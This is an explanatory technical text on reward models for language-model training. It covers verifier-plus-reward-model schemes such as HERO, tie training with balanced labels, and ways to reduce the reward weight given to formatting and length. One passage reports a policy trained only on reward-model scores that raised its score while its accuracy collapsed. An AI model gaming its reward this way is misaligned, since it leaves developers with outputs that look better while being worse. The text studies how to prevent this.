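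Because of this correlation, a developer could always prefer the shorter response, without checking any answers, and still favour the correct one in many mixed pairs. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) tests such a scheme, which samples two responses and labels the shorter one as chosen. It also describes an earlier scheme that prefers the shorter of two correct responses but the longer of two incorrect ones. An additive score can't represent the earlier scheme, because the two kinds of pair push the length weight in opposite directions, and equal numbers of each would cancel out. A model can fit both kinds only if it can tell whether a response is correct and treat length differently in each case.

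### Ranking responses after a verifier has sorted them

The brevity schemes rank correct solutions by length. A reward model could rank them on more than length, but using its scores as the only reward is risky. In *Hybrid Reinforcement*, Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) trained a policy only on the scores of AceMath-7B, a reward model for mathematics, using problems whose answers are hard for a program to check. The average score rose from below 5 to over 30 in the first 100 steps, but accuracy on MATH-500 fell from about 75% at step 50 to below 20% at step 100, and then almost to zero. On problems with easily checked answers, the same reward model raised accuracy to about 80% without a collapse.

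Their alternative, HERO, sorts the responses with a verifier first and lets the reward model rank them only within each group. A correct response with reward-model score $r$ receives

$$1 - \delta + 2\delta\,\frac{r - r_{\min}}{r_{\max} - r_{\min}},$$

where $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest scores among the correct responses. Wrong responses get the same treatment around 0 instead of 1. For easily checked problems, Tao and colleagues set $\delta$ to 0.05. Every correct response then receives between 0.95 and 1.05 and every wrong one between −0.05 and 0.05, so no amount of formatting can lift a response that fails the check above one that passes it.

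The experiment compared HERO with each of its parts by training a 4-billion-parameter model on 2,000 problems with easily checked answers. The table gives average accuracy on four tests with easily checked answers and two without.

| Reward | Easily checked tests | Other tests |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 56.4% | 54.6% |
| Verifier only | 58.3% | 57.1% |
| HERO | 62.0% | 66.3% |

Adding the two rewards together helped much less. With three weightings, accuracy on the easily checked tests was between 55.9% and 58.7%, about the same as with the verifier alone.

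These gains don't show how much ranking the correct responses contributed, because HERO also ranks the wrong ones. Tao and colleagues found that ranking the wrong responses mattered more. When they gave all correct responses the same reward and ranked only the wrong ones, accuracy on the easily checked tests was 61.4%, close to the full method's 62.0%. On the harder-to-check problems, accuracy was 68.4% with this version and 73.2% with the full method, so ranking the correct responses may have helped more there. These comparisons are rough because the runs may differ in other settings.

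Ranking the responses that a verifier marks wrong should help, regardless of style, because verifiers reject many correct answers over their format. On 250 problems chosen for being hard to check, the best rule-based verifier recognised only 68.4% of the correct answers, and another recognised 38.6%. The rejected responses therefore include correct answers, and a reward model that scores these higher restores information about correctness.

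Tao and colleagues took groups of responses from one training step and measured the chance that the reward model AceMath-7B scored a correct response above an incorrect one. The median across groups was 0.92, although in about one group in seven the model did little better than guessing. Its developers trained it on checked mathematical answers, so its ranking of correct solutions may reflect how sound the reasoning looks. A reward model trained on votes for the nicer response might rank the same solutions by layout. Tao and colleagues measured only HERO's effect on accuracy, so it isn't clear whether HERO changed how the solutions looked.

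The narrow range works as intended only when the group contains a response that fails the check. If all four responses are correct and score 2.0, 2.1, 2.2 and 2.3, HERO would turn those scores into 0.95, 0.98, 1.02 and 1.05. If GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, the advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34 again, whatever the value of $\delta$. With three correct solutions and one wrong one, the correct solutions get advantages of about 0.47, 0.58 and 0.69, and the wrong one gets −1.73.

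HERO also gives less weight to prompts on which the reward model's scores are close together, which could help. As Tao and colleagues write it, the weight multiplies every reward in the group, so dividing by the standard deviation would cancel it. But accuracy on the easily checked tests rose from 60.8% to 62.0% with the weighting, which suggests that their code applies the weight after the division or doesn't divide. A developer who wants small differences between correct solutions to stay small has to do one or the other.

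## Can pairs of equal correctness be used to reduce the weight of style?

HERO and similar methods limit how much a reward model's style weight affects the policy, but they don't change the weight itself. To reduce the weight, a developer can change the labels on the pairs of equally correct responses.

Take two copies of the same vacuum-cleaner solution, one with headings and bold text and one without, and let $m$ be the reward gap in favour of the formatted copy. If a rater chooses that copy, the loss is $-\log\sigma(m)$ and training widens the gap. With balanced labels, the developer overrides the rater and either flips a coin or enters the pair twice, once in each direction. The average loss and its derivative are then

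$$\ell(m) = -\tfrac12\big[\log\sigma(m) + \log\sigma(-m)\big], \qquad \frac{d\ell}{dm} = \tfrac12\tanh\!\left(\frac m2\right).$$

The formula is the same as for a tie label split in half, but here the rater did have a preference. The table shows how strongly each label pushes the gap up or down, as a multiple of the step size.

| Label | Gap of −2 | Gap of 0 | Gap of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formatted copy chosen | +0.88 | +0.50 | +0.12 |
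| Plain copy chosen | −0.12 | −0.50 | −0.88 |
| Balanced | +0.38 | 0 | −0.38 |

The pair is identical in all three rows, so only the label determines whether it raises or lowers the style weight. The update is larger when the label contradicts the model's ranking, so random labels don't simply cancel out. At a gap of 2 in favor of the formatted copy, labeling the plain copy as better lowers the gap by 0.88, while labeling the formatted copy as better raises it by only 0.12.

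Always choosing the plain copy would reduce the gap faster, but would then push it below zero, so that the model penalised headings. Balanced labels have no effect once the gap is zero.

In the additive score, the reward gap $m$ in a balanced pair comes only from style, so the derivative of the loss with respect to each style weight is $\tfrac12\tanh(m/2)\,\Delta s_k$, where $\Delta s_k$ is the difference in style feature $k$ between the two responses. For small gaps, the loss is approximately $\log 2 + m^2/8$. Balanced pairs therefore work like a penalty on squared reward gaps that applies only where style differs.

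The earlier worked example shows how much this can matter. There, raters pick the correct answer in 90% of mixed pairs and always choose by style when correctness is equal. Suppose 75% of pairs are equally correct, and the developer balances the labels on some of them and leaves the rest alone. Solving the same two equations with the new labels gives:

| Equal-correctness pairs with balanced labels | Correctness weight, $a$ | Three style features together, $3b$ | Predicted chance that a plain correct answer beats a wrong one with all three features |
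|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.26 | 6.03 | 31% |
| 25% | 3.10 | 2.83 | 57% |
| 50% | 2.49 | 1.52 | 73% |
| 75% | 2.26 | 0.69 | 83% |
| All | 2.20 | 0 | 90% |

In the example, balancing a quarter of the equally correct pairs is enough to put the plain correct answer ahead. The first quarter has the largest effect because the raters never choose the less formatted answer in these pairs. A few labels that favor it raise the training loss for near-certain predictions that the more formatted answer will win.

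### Adding ties to the data

A developer can also keep the existing labels and add new pairs whose labels are balanced. Moya and colleagues call this tie training in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*. The two responses in each added pair have equal value but differ in spurious features, and the pair is labeled at random. The loss function stays the same.

Their equilibrium formula for DPO, which earlier showed how style gains weight, also shows how ties reduce it. Let $\alpha$ be the share of ordinary pairs in the mixture, and let $\sigma^2$ be the average squared style difference within the ties. With one causal feature and one spurious feature, solving their equations for the mixture gives a spurious weight of

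$$\tilde\theta_s = \frac2\beta\cdot\frac{\Sigma_{cc}\,\mu_s - \Sigma_{cs}\,\mu_c}{\Sigma_{cc}\Sigma_{ss} - \Sigma_{cs}^2 + \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\,\Sigma_{cc}\,\sigma^2}.$$

The numerator is the same as without ties. The ties only add a positive term to the denominator, so the weight shrinks towards zero and never changes sign. If the style feature is unrelated to the causal one, ties multiply its weight by

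$$\frac{\alpha\,\Sigma_{ss}}{\alpha\,\Sigma_{ss} + (1-\alpha)\,\sigma^2}.$$

If 30% of the pairs are ties and their style differs as much as in the ordinary pairs, 70% of the weight of style remains. If the squared style differences are five times as large in the ties as in the ordinary pairs, 32% remains. Ties between two responses with nearly the same layout barely change the weight of layout.

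Ties can also change the correctness weight, although they don't affect it directly. When style and correctness are correlated in the data, the fit splits the weight between them. In a simulation with correlated features, Moya and colleagues found that adding ties moved the causal weights closer to the values they would have had if the model had not been given the spurious features. The distance from those values fell to about a fifth of what it was without ties.

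Theorem 6.2 in the same paper covers many features at once. Under its assumptions, tie training doesn't increase, and usually lowers, the combined contribution of the spurious features to the reward gaps. It also limits the harm if a style that accompanied quality in training stops doing so later. The theorem keeps the assumptions of the equilibrium formula (a log-linear policy, fixed features and small reward gaps) and requires the two responses in a tie to have identical causal features. Features and weights must be bounded, and a stability condition rules out ties that would strengthen the influence of spurious features through their correlations with causal ones.

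When style features are correlated, using ties to reduce the weight on one can raise the weight on another and leave their combined effect almost the same. Suppose length and headings are each scaled so that the average squared difference within pairs is 1. Each has a weight of 0.10, neither is related to correctness, and their differences have a correlation of 0.8. The developer adds a very large number of ties that differ only in headings. The weight on headings falls to zero, but the weight on length rises to 0.18 because length now accounts for the labels that headings used to explain. The typical reward gap due to style barely changes, from 0.19 to 0.18. A developer who uses ties to reduce the weight on one style feature should therefore check the weights on the others.

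### The hotel experiments

Moya and colleagues tested tie training on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model with about one billion parameters. They generated hotel descriptions and trained the model to pick the better of two hotels. A hotel's true value depended on its price, distance, star rating and amenities. Seven other details, such as street number, building age and lobby size, had no effect on value but correlated almost perfectly with it in the 5,000 training pairs.

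The ties were pairs of hotels with nearly equal value, and they made up 30% of the enlarged training set. In informative ties, one hotel had the most desirable setting for each of the seven details and the other had the least desirable. In uninformative ties, the details were still correlated with value, so two hotels of similar value also had similar details. Two further runs mixed both kinds. The table gives accuracy on new pairs in which the correlation between the details and value was kept, removed or reversed.

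| Training data | Kept | Removed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs only | 92.3% | 74.0% | 64.2% |
| With uninformative ties | 91.2% | 81.9% | 76.9% |
| With ties, 10% of them informative | 90.8% | 84.1% | 81.7% |
| With ties, 25% of them informative | 89.4% | 83.4% | 83.2% |
| With informative ties | 92.4% | 82.9% | 86.7% |

Informative ties raised accuracy on the reversed test by more than 22 points and left it almost unchanged where the correlation held. The models with ties also had more training data, which alone could have helped. But both pure types of tie added the same amount of data, and informative ties scored 10 points higher than the other type on the reversed test. In a separate experiment with a small neural network, accuracy on reversed data stayed near 25% as the number of ordinary pairs grew from 2,000 to 128,000. When a quarter of the pairs were ties, it reached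 about 70%.

The middle column supports the theory less. When the seven details carried no information, uninformative ties improved accuracy by 7.9 points and informative ties by 8.9, so the style contrast hardly mattered. The model trained on informative ties also did better on the reversed test than on this test, although a model that ignored the details should score about the same on both.

This may be because informative ties change all seven details together, which constrains only their total effect. The model could still favour large lobbies and older buildings equally. Those weights would cancel when all the details change together, as in the reversed test, but cause errors when they vary separately. If that's right, ties should vary headings, lists and bold text in different combinations instead of always comparing a fully formatted answer with a plain one.

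Even a small share of ties helped. In a sweep over five random seeds, accuracy on the reversed test rose from 64.1% to 75.5% when ties made up 10% of the data, and to 86.4% when they made up 50%.

### Choosing which ties to add

A tie has no effect if the model already scores its two responses equally, since $\tanh(0) = 0$. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya and colleagues use this to choose a small set of ties from a larger pool. They first train a model on the ordinary pairs, then use it to score every tie.

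One of their scores, the tie's influence, estimates how far the trained weights would move if the tie counted slightly in the loss, and whether that move would reduce the squared reward gaps caused by style. The estimate accounts for how much the move would raise the loss on the ordinary pairs. A few ties have negative influence and would increase the gaps. Calculating influence for a language model takes a lot of computation, because it requires a gradient for every tie and an estimate of the loss's curvature.

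The cheaper score is the size of the reward gap, $|m|$, which needs only the probabilities that the model and its reference assign to the two responses. If the style differences in the pool follow a normal distribution with the same pattern of variation as the training data, a tie's expected benefit is proportional to

$$m\tanh\!\left(\frac m2\right).$$

A tie with a gap of 4 is then worth about eight times as much as one with a gap of 1. Under these assumptions, no other rule that uses only the gaps does better on average.

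Pairing the highest- and lowest-scoring of several correct solutions reinforces style when the highest-scoring one is labelled as chosen. If the labels were balanced, the same pairs would be among the most useful for reducing the weight of style.

Moya and colleagues tested both scores on a new version of the hotel task and on a task with emojis. For the emoji task, they took pairs of safe and unsafe responses from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public safety dataset, and inserted small blue diamonds, usually putting more in the safe response. The safe response was always the preferred one. Each tie paired a safe response containing diamonds with the same response without them. They again used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, with 5,000 ordinary pairs and a pool of 2,000 ties.

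| Test | No ties | 500 random ties | 500 ties with the largest gaps | All 2,000 ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels, correlation reversed | 30.5% | 74.6% | 92.1% | 95.3% |
| Hotels, correlation removed | 73.4% | 85.7% | 92.9% | 95.8% |
| Emojis, correlation reversed | — | 59.3% | 68.4% | 75.5% |
| Emojis, correlation removed | 71.1% | 77.5% | 81.3% | 84.0% |

On hotels, choosing by gap worked about as well as choosing by influence, and on emojis it worked better. The removed-correlation test matters because a model that had learned to dislike diamonds would also do well when the correlation was reversed. Accuracy rose both when the correlation was removed and when it was reversed. With the full pool, the typical reward gap between a response with diamonds and the same response without them fell from about 4.5 to 0.8.

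The model improved on emojis, but its accuracy fell from 96.1% to 92.6% where diamonds still indicated the safe response, because it now used that cue less. On hotels, accuracy in the original setting stayed at about 98%.

These results come from models trained from the start on ordinary pairs and ties together. When Moya and colleagues instead continued training the model that had already learned the shortcut, accuracy improved but the reward gaps due to style didn't shrink. On hotels, the average squared gap rose from 27.4 to 32.8 with all 2,000 ties, and accuracy with the correlation removed rose to 86.9%. Adding ties at the end of training may therefore improve a test score without reducing the weight given to style.

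They repeated the tests on Qwen3-4B, a larger model, with a single random seed. With 500 ties, choosing them by gap gave 62.6% on the reversed hotel test, compared with 27.2% for choosing them at random. On emojis, the figures were 71.1% and 63.4%.

Neither paper tests a reward model trained on human votes or uses pairs of correct solutions to real problems. The language-model tests measure only which of two given responses the model favours, so it isn't known whether tie training changes how much formatting a model uses when it writes.

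### How to establish that a pair is equal

In the emoji experiment, the two responses in each tied pair were equally correct because they were identical except that one had its diamonds removed. A program can make similar pairs by removing bold text and headings, without a verifier or anyone knowing whether the solution is correct.

That approach works only for features that a program can remove cleanly. Length isn't one of them, because changing it often changes the content too. Even Moya and colleagues' example of a tie is doubtful. They treat "Excellent service, prime location" as equal in value to a version with a detailed list of amenities, but a traveller who needs parking would prefer the list.

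For mathematics and code, a developer could use a verifier to find natural pairs in which both responses are correct. These pairs differ in many ways at once, so balanced labels would also reduce the weight of style features that nobody had thought to list. But a verifier that checks only the final answer would accept a solution that reached the correct answer by faulty reasoning. Pairing that solution with a sound one and balancing the labels would teach the model that the faulty reasoning doesn't matter.

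The two responses don't have to be exactly equal in correctness. In simulations by Moya and colleagues, ties with small differences in the causal features still reduced the spurious weights, as long as the spurious differences were much larger. Larger mistakes, such as giving a balanced label to a pair with one correct and one incorrect response, also reduce the weight on correctness. If raters pick the correct response in 90% of such pairs, and one in ten of the pairs gets a balanced label by mistake, the correct response wins only 86% of the time and the fitted correctness weight falls from 2.20 to 1.82.

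Mistakes in judging correctness are worse when they depend on style than when they are random. Suppose a judge overlooks errors in well-formatted answers, and so labels a plain correct answer and a formatted wrong one as equally correct. In the additive score, the gap between them is $a - 3b$. Balanced labels push this gap towards zero, which lowers the correctness weight and raises the style weights. With $a = 2.2$ and $b = 0$, each false tie lowers $a$ and raises each $b$ by 0.4 times the step size. Genuine ties can't prevent this at the start, because they have no effect while $b$ is zero. If enough false ties enter the data, good formatting will make up for an error in the model's scores.

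This objection is serious when the judge who certifies the ties is as easily misled as the raters who labelled the original data. A more careful judge can still help. Suppose the original raters read quickly, and the developer can use a slower check, such as working through each step or searching for each claim. Pairs that remain equal after the slower check will often differ in whatever impressed the quick readers, and balanced labels on those pairs will reduce the weight on it. They can't remove the weight on anything that also misleads the careful judge.

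Experts can check 500 pairs by hand, but the check matters more when developers select ties by reward gap, because a large gap can also mean that one response is better. Suppose 100 of 2,000 candidate ties contain an undetected error, and all 100 have large gaps. If the developer keeps the 500 candidates with the largest gaps, false ties make up 20% of the selection, compared with 5% of all the candidates. Moya and colleagues avoided this problem by building every tie from a single response, but a developer who used natural pairs would face it.

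Flipping a coin can be a better way to label these pairs than asking a careful judge which response is slightly better, because style can't influence the coin flip. The smaller the difference in quality, the less the judge's label conveys about quality and the more easily style can sway the judge. If the judge were always right and the better response were the more formatted one half the time, the judge's labels would reduce the style weight about as well as random ones.

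### Other ways to change the data

A developer who balances labels on edited copies must name the style feature in advance. RRM, a 2025 method for training reward models, removes this requirement. As Moya and colleagues describe it, RRM takes two responses written for other prompts and labels them a tie for the current one. For the vacuum-cleaner problem, these might be a recipe and a formatted travel guide. Neither answers the question, so the developer doesn't have to check them for correctness or decide which features count as style.

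RRM's pairs are easy to make, but the theory of tie training doesn't cover them. Two responses to different prompts usually differ in content as well as style, so these ties can also reduce the weight of features such as sound reasoning, if the model can detect those features without using the prompt. A flexible model might also learn to ignore formatting in off-topic answers while still rewarding it in correct ones. This can't happen with the additive score, which applies the same style weights to every response.

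Counterfactual augmentation for length, another 2025 method that Moya and colleagues compare with their own, also builds tie-like pairs, but specifically to reduce length bias. The developer must already know that length is the problem and have a way to vary it without changing the content. According to Moya and colleagues, many of the added pairs remain after filtering in both this method and RRM, so training takes more compute.

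A developer could instead give less weight to pairs whose labels seem to depend on style. In the worked example with 75% equal-correctness pairs, counting each of them as a third of a pair has the same effect as reducing their share to 50%. The combined style weight falls from 6.03 to 3.32, and the plain correct answer is only just ahead of the formatted wrong one. Counting each as a ninth reduces the combined weight to 1.64, still slightly more than the 1.52 left by balancing half of them. To use this method on real data, the developer needs a way to detect that style decided a label, such as changing the style and checking whether the preferred response changes.

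Dropping the pairs altogether takes the same idea to its limit. The rule used for the legal dataset discarded comparisons that tied on every content criterion. Applying this rule requires judging each criterion, but it doesn't require any knowledge of style. In the additive model, dropping these pairs loses no information about correctness.

In the worked example, either dropping or balancing all the equally correct pairs reduces the style weight to zero. The two methods differ when style also gains weight from another source, such as mixed pairs in which raters missed an error and chose the better-formatted answer. Dropping the equally correct pairs leaves that weight in place, while balancing them reduces it. Under the equilibrium formula, balancing halves the weight if the balanced pairs make up half the data and vary in style as much as the mixed pairs, and if style is unrelated to correctness.

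| Change to the data | What the developer must know about correctness | What the developer must know about style |
|---|---|---|
| Balance labels on natural pairs | Which pairs are equal | Nothing, if the pairs vary in style |
| Add edited copies with balanced labels | Nothing, if the edit leaves content unchanged | Which feature to edit |
| Add RRM's neutral pairs | Nothing | Nothing |
| Add pairs that vary length | That both versions have the same content | That length is the problem |
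| Give style-sensitive pairs less weight | Nothing, if style can be varied without changing content | Whether style decided the label |
| Drop pairs that tie on all content criteria | How the responses compare on each criterion | Nothing |

### Preferences worth keeping

Balanced labels reduce the weight of every feature that differs within the pairs, whether or not the developer intends it. Suppose a developer collects all the mathematics pairs in a dataset where both solutions are correct and balances their labels. Some raters chose the solution with more headings, some chose the one that explained why each step follows, and others chose the one with a method that a pupil could reuse. Training would reduce the weight of all three features. HelpSteer2 annotators often gave clarity as a reason for their choices, so the loss of useful preferences could be considerable.

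For this reason, tie training requires responses of equal value, which is stricter than equal correctness. The one-line vacuum-cleaner solution and the full-sentence solution are equally correct, but they shouldn't get a balanced label if the developer wants explanations. A better pair would be two copies of the full-sentence solution, one with bold text and one without.

A developer can keep the rater's label on pairs that differ in explanation or method, and add balanced pairs that differ only in formatting. But raters may choose the clearer explanation partly for its headings, so the first kind of pair can still raise the weight on headings while the second lowers it. The final weight depends on how many pairs of each kind there are and how much their formatting differs, so the developer would have to measure it on new solutions.

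Whether formatting helps can also depend on the prompt. A table may make a comparison of five phones easier to read, while headings add little to a three-step sum. The additive score uses the same formatting weight for both, so ties built from arithmetic solutions would also lower the scores of responses with useful tables. A more flexible model could learn the distinction, but only if the balanced pairs come from prompts where formatting doesn't help and the ordinary preferences are kept for prompts where it does.
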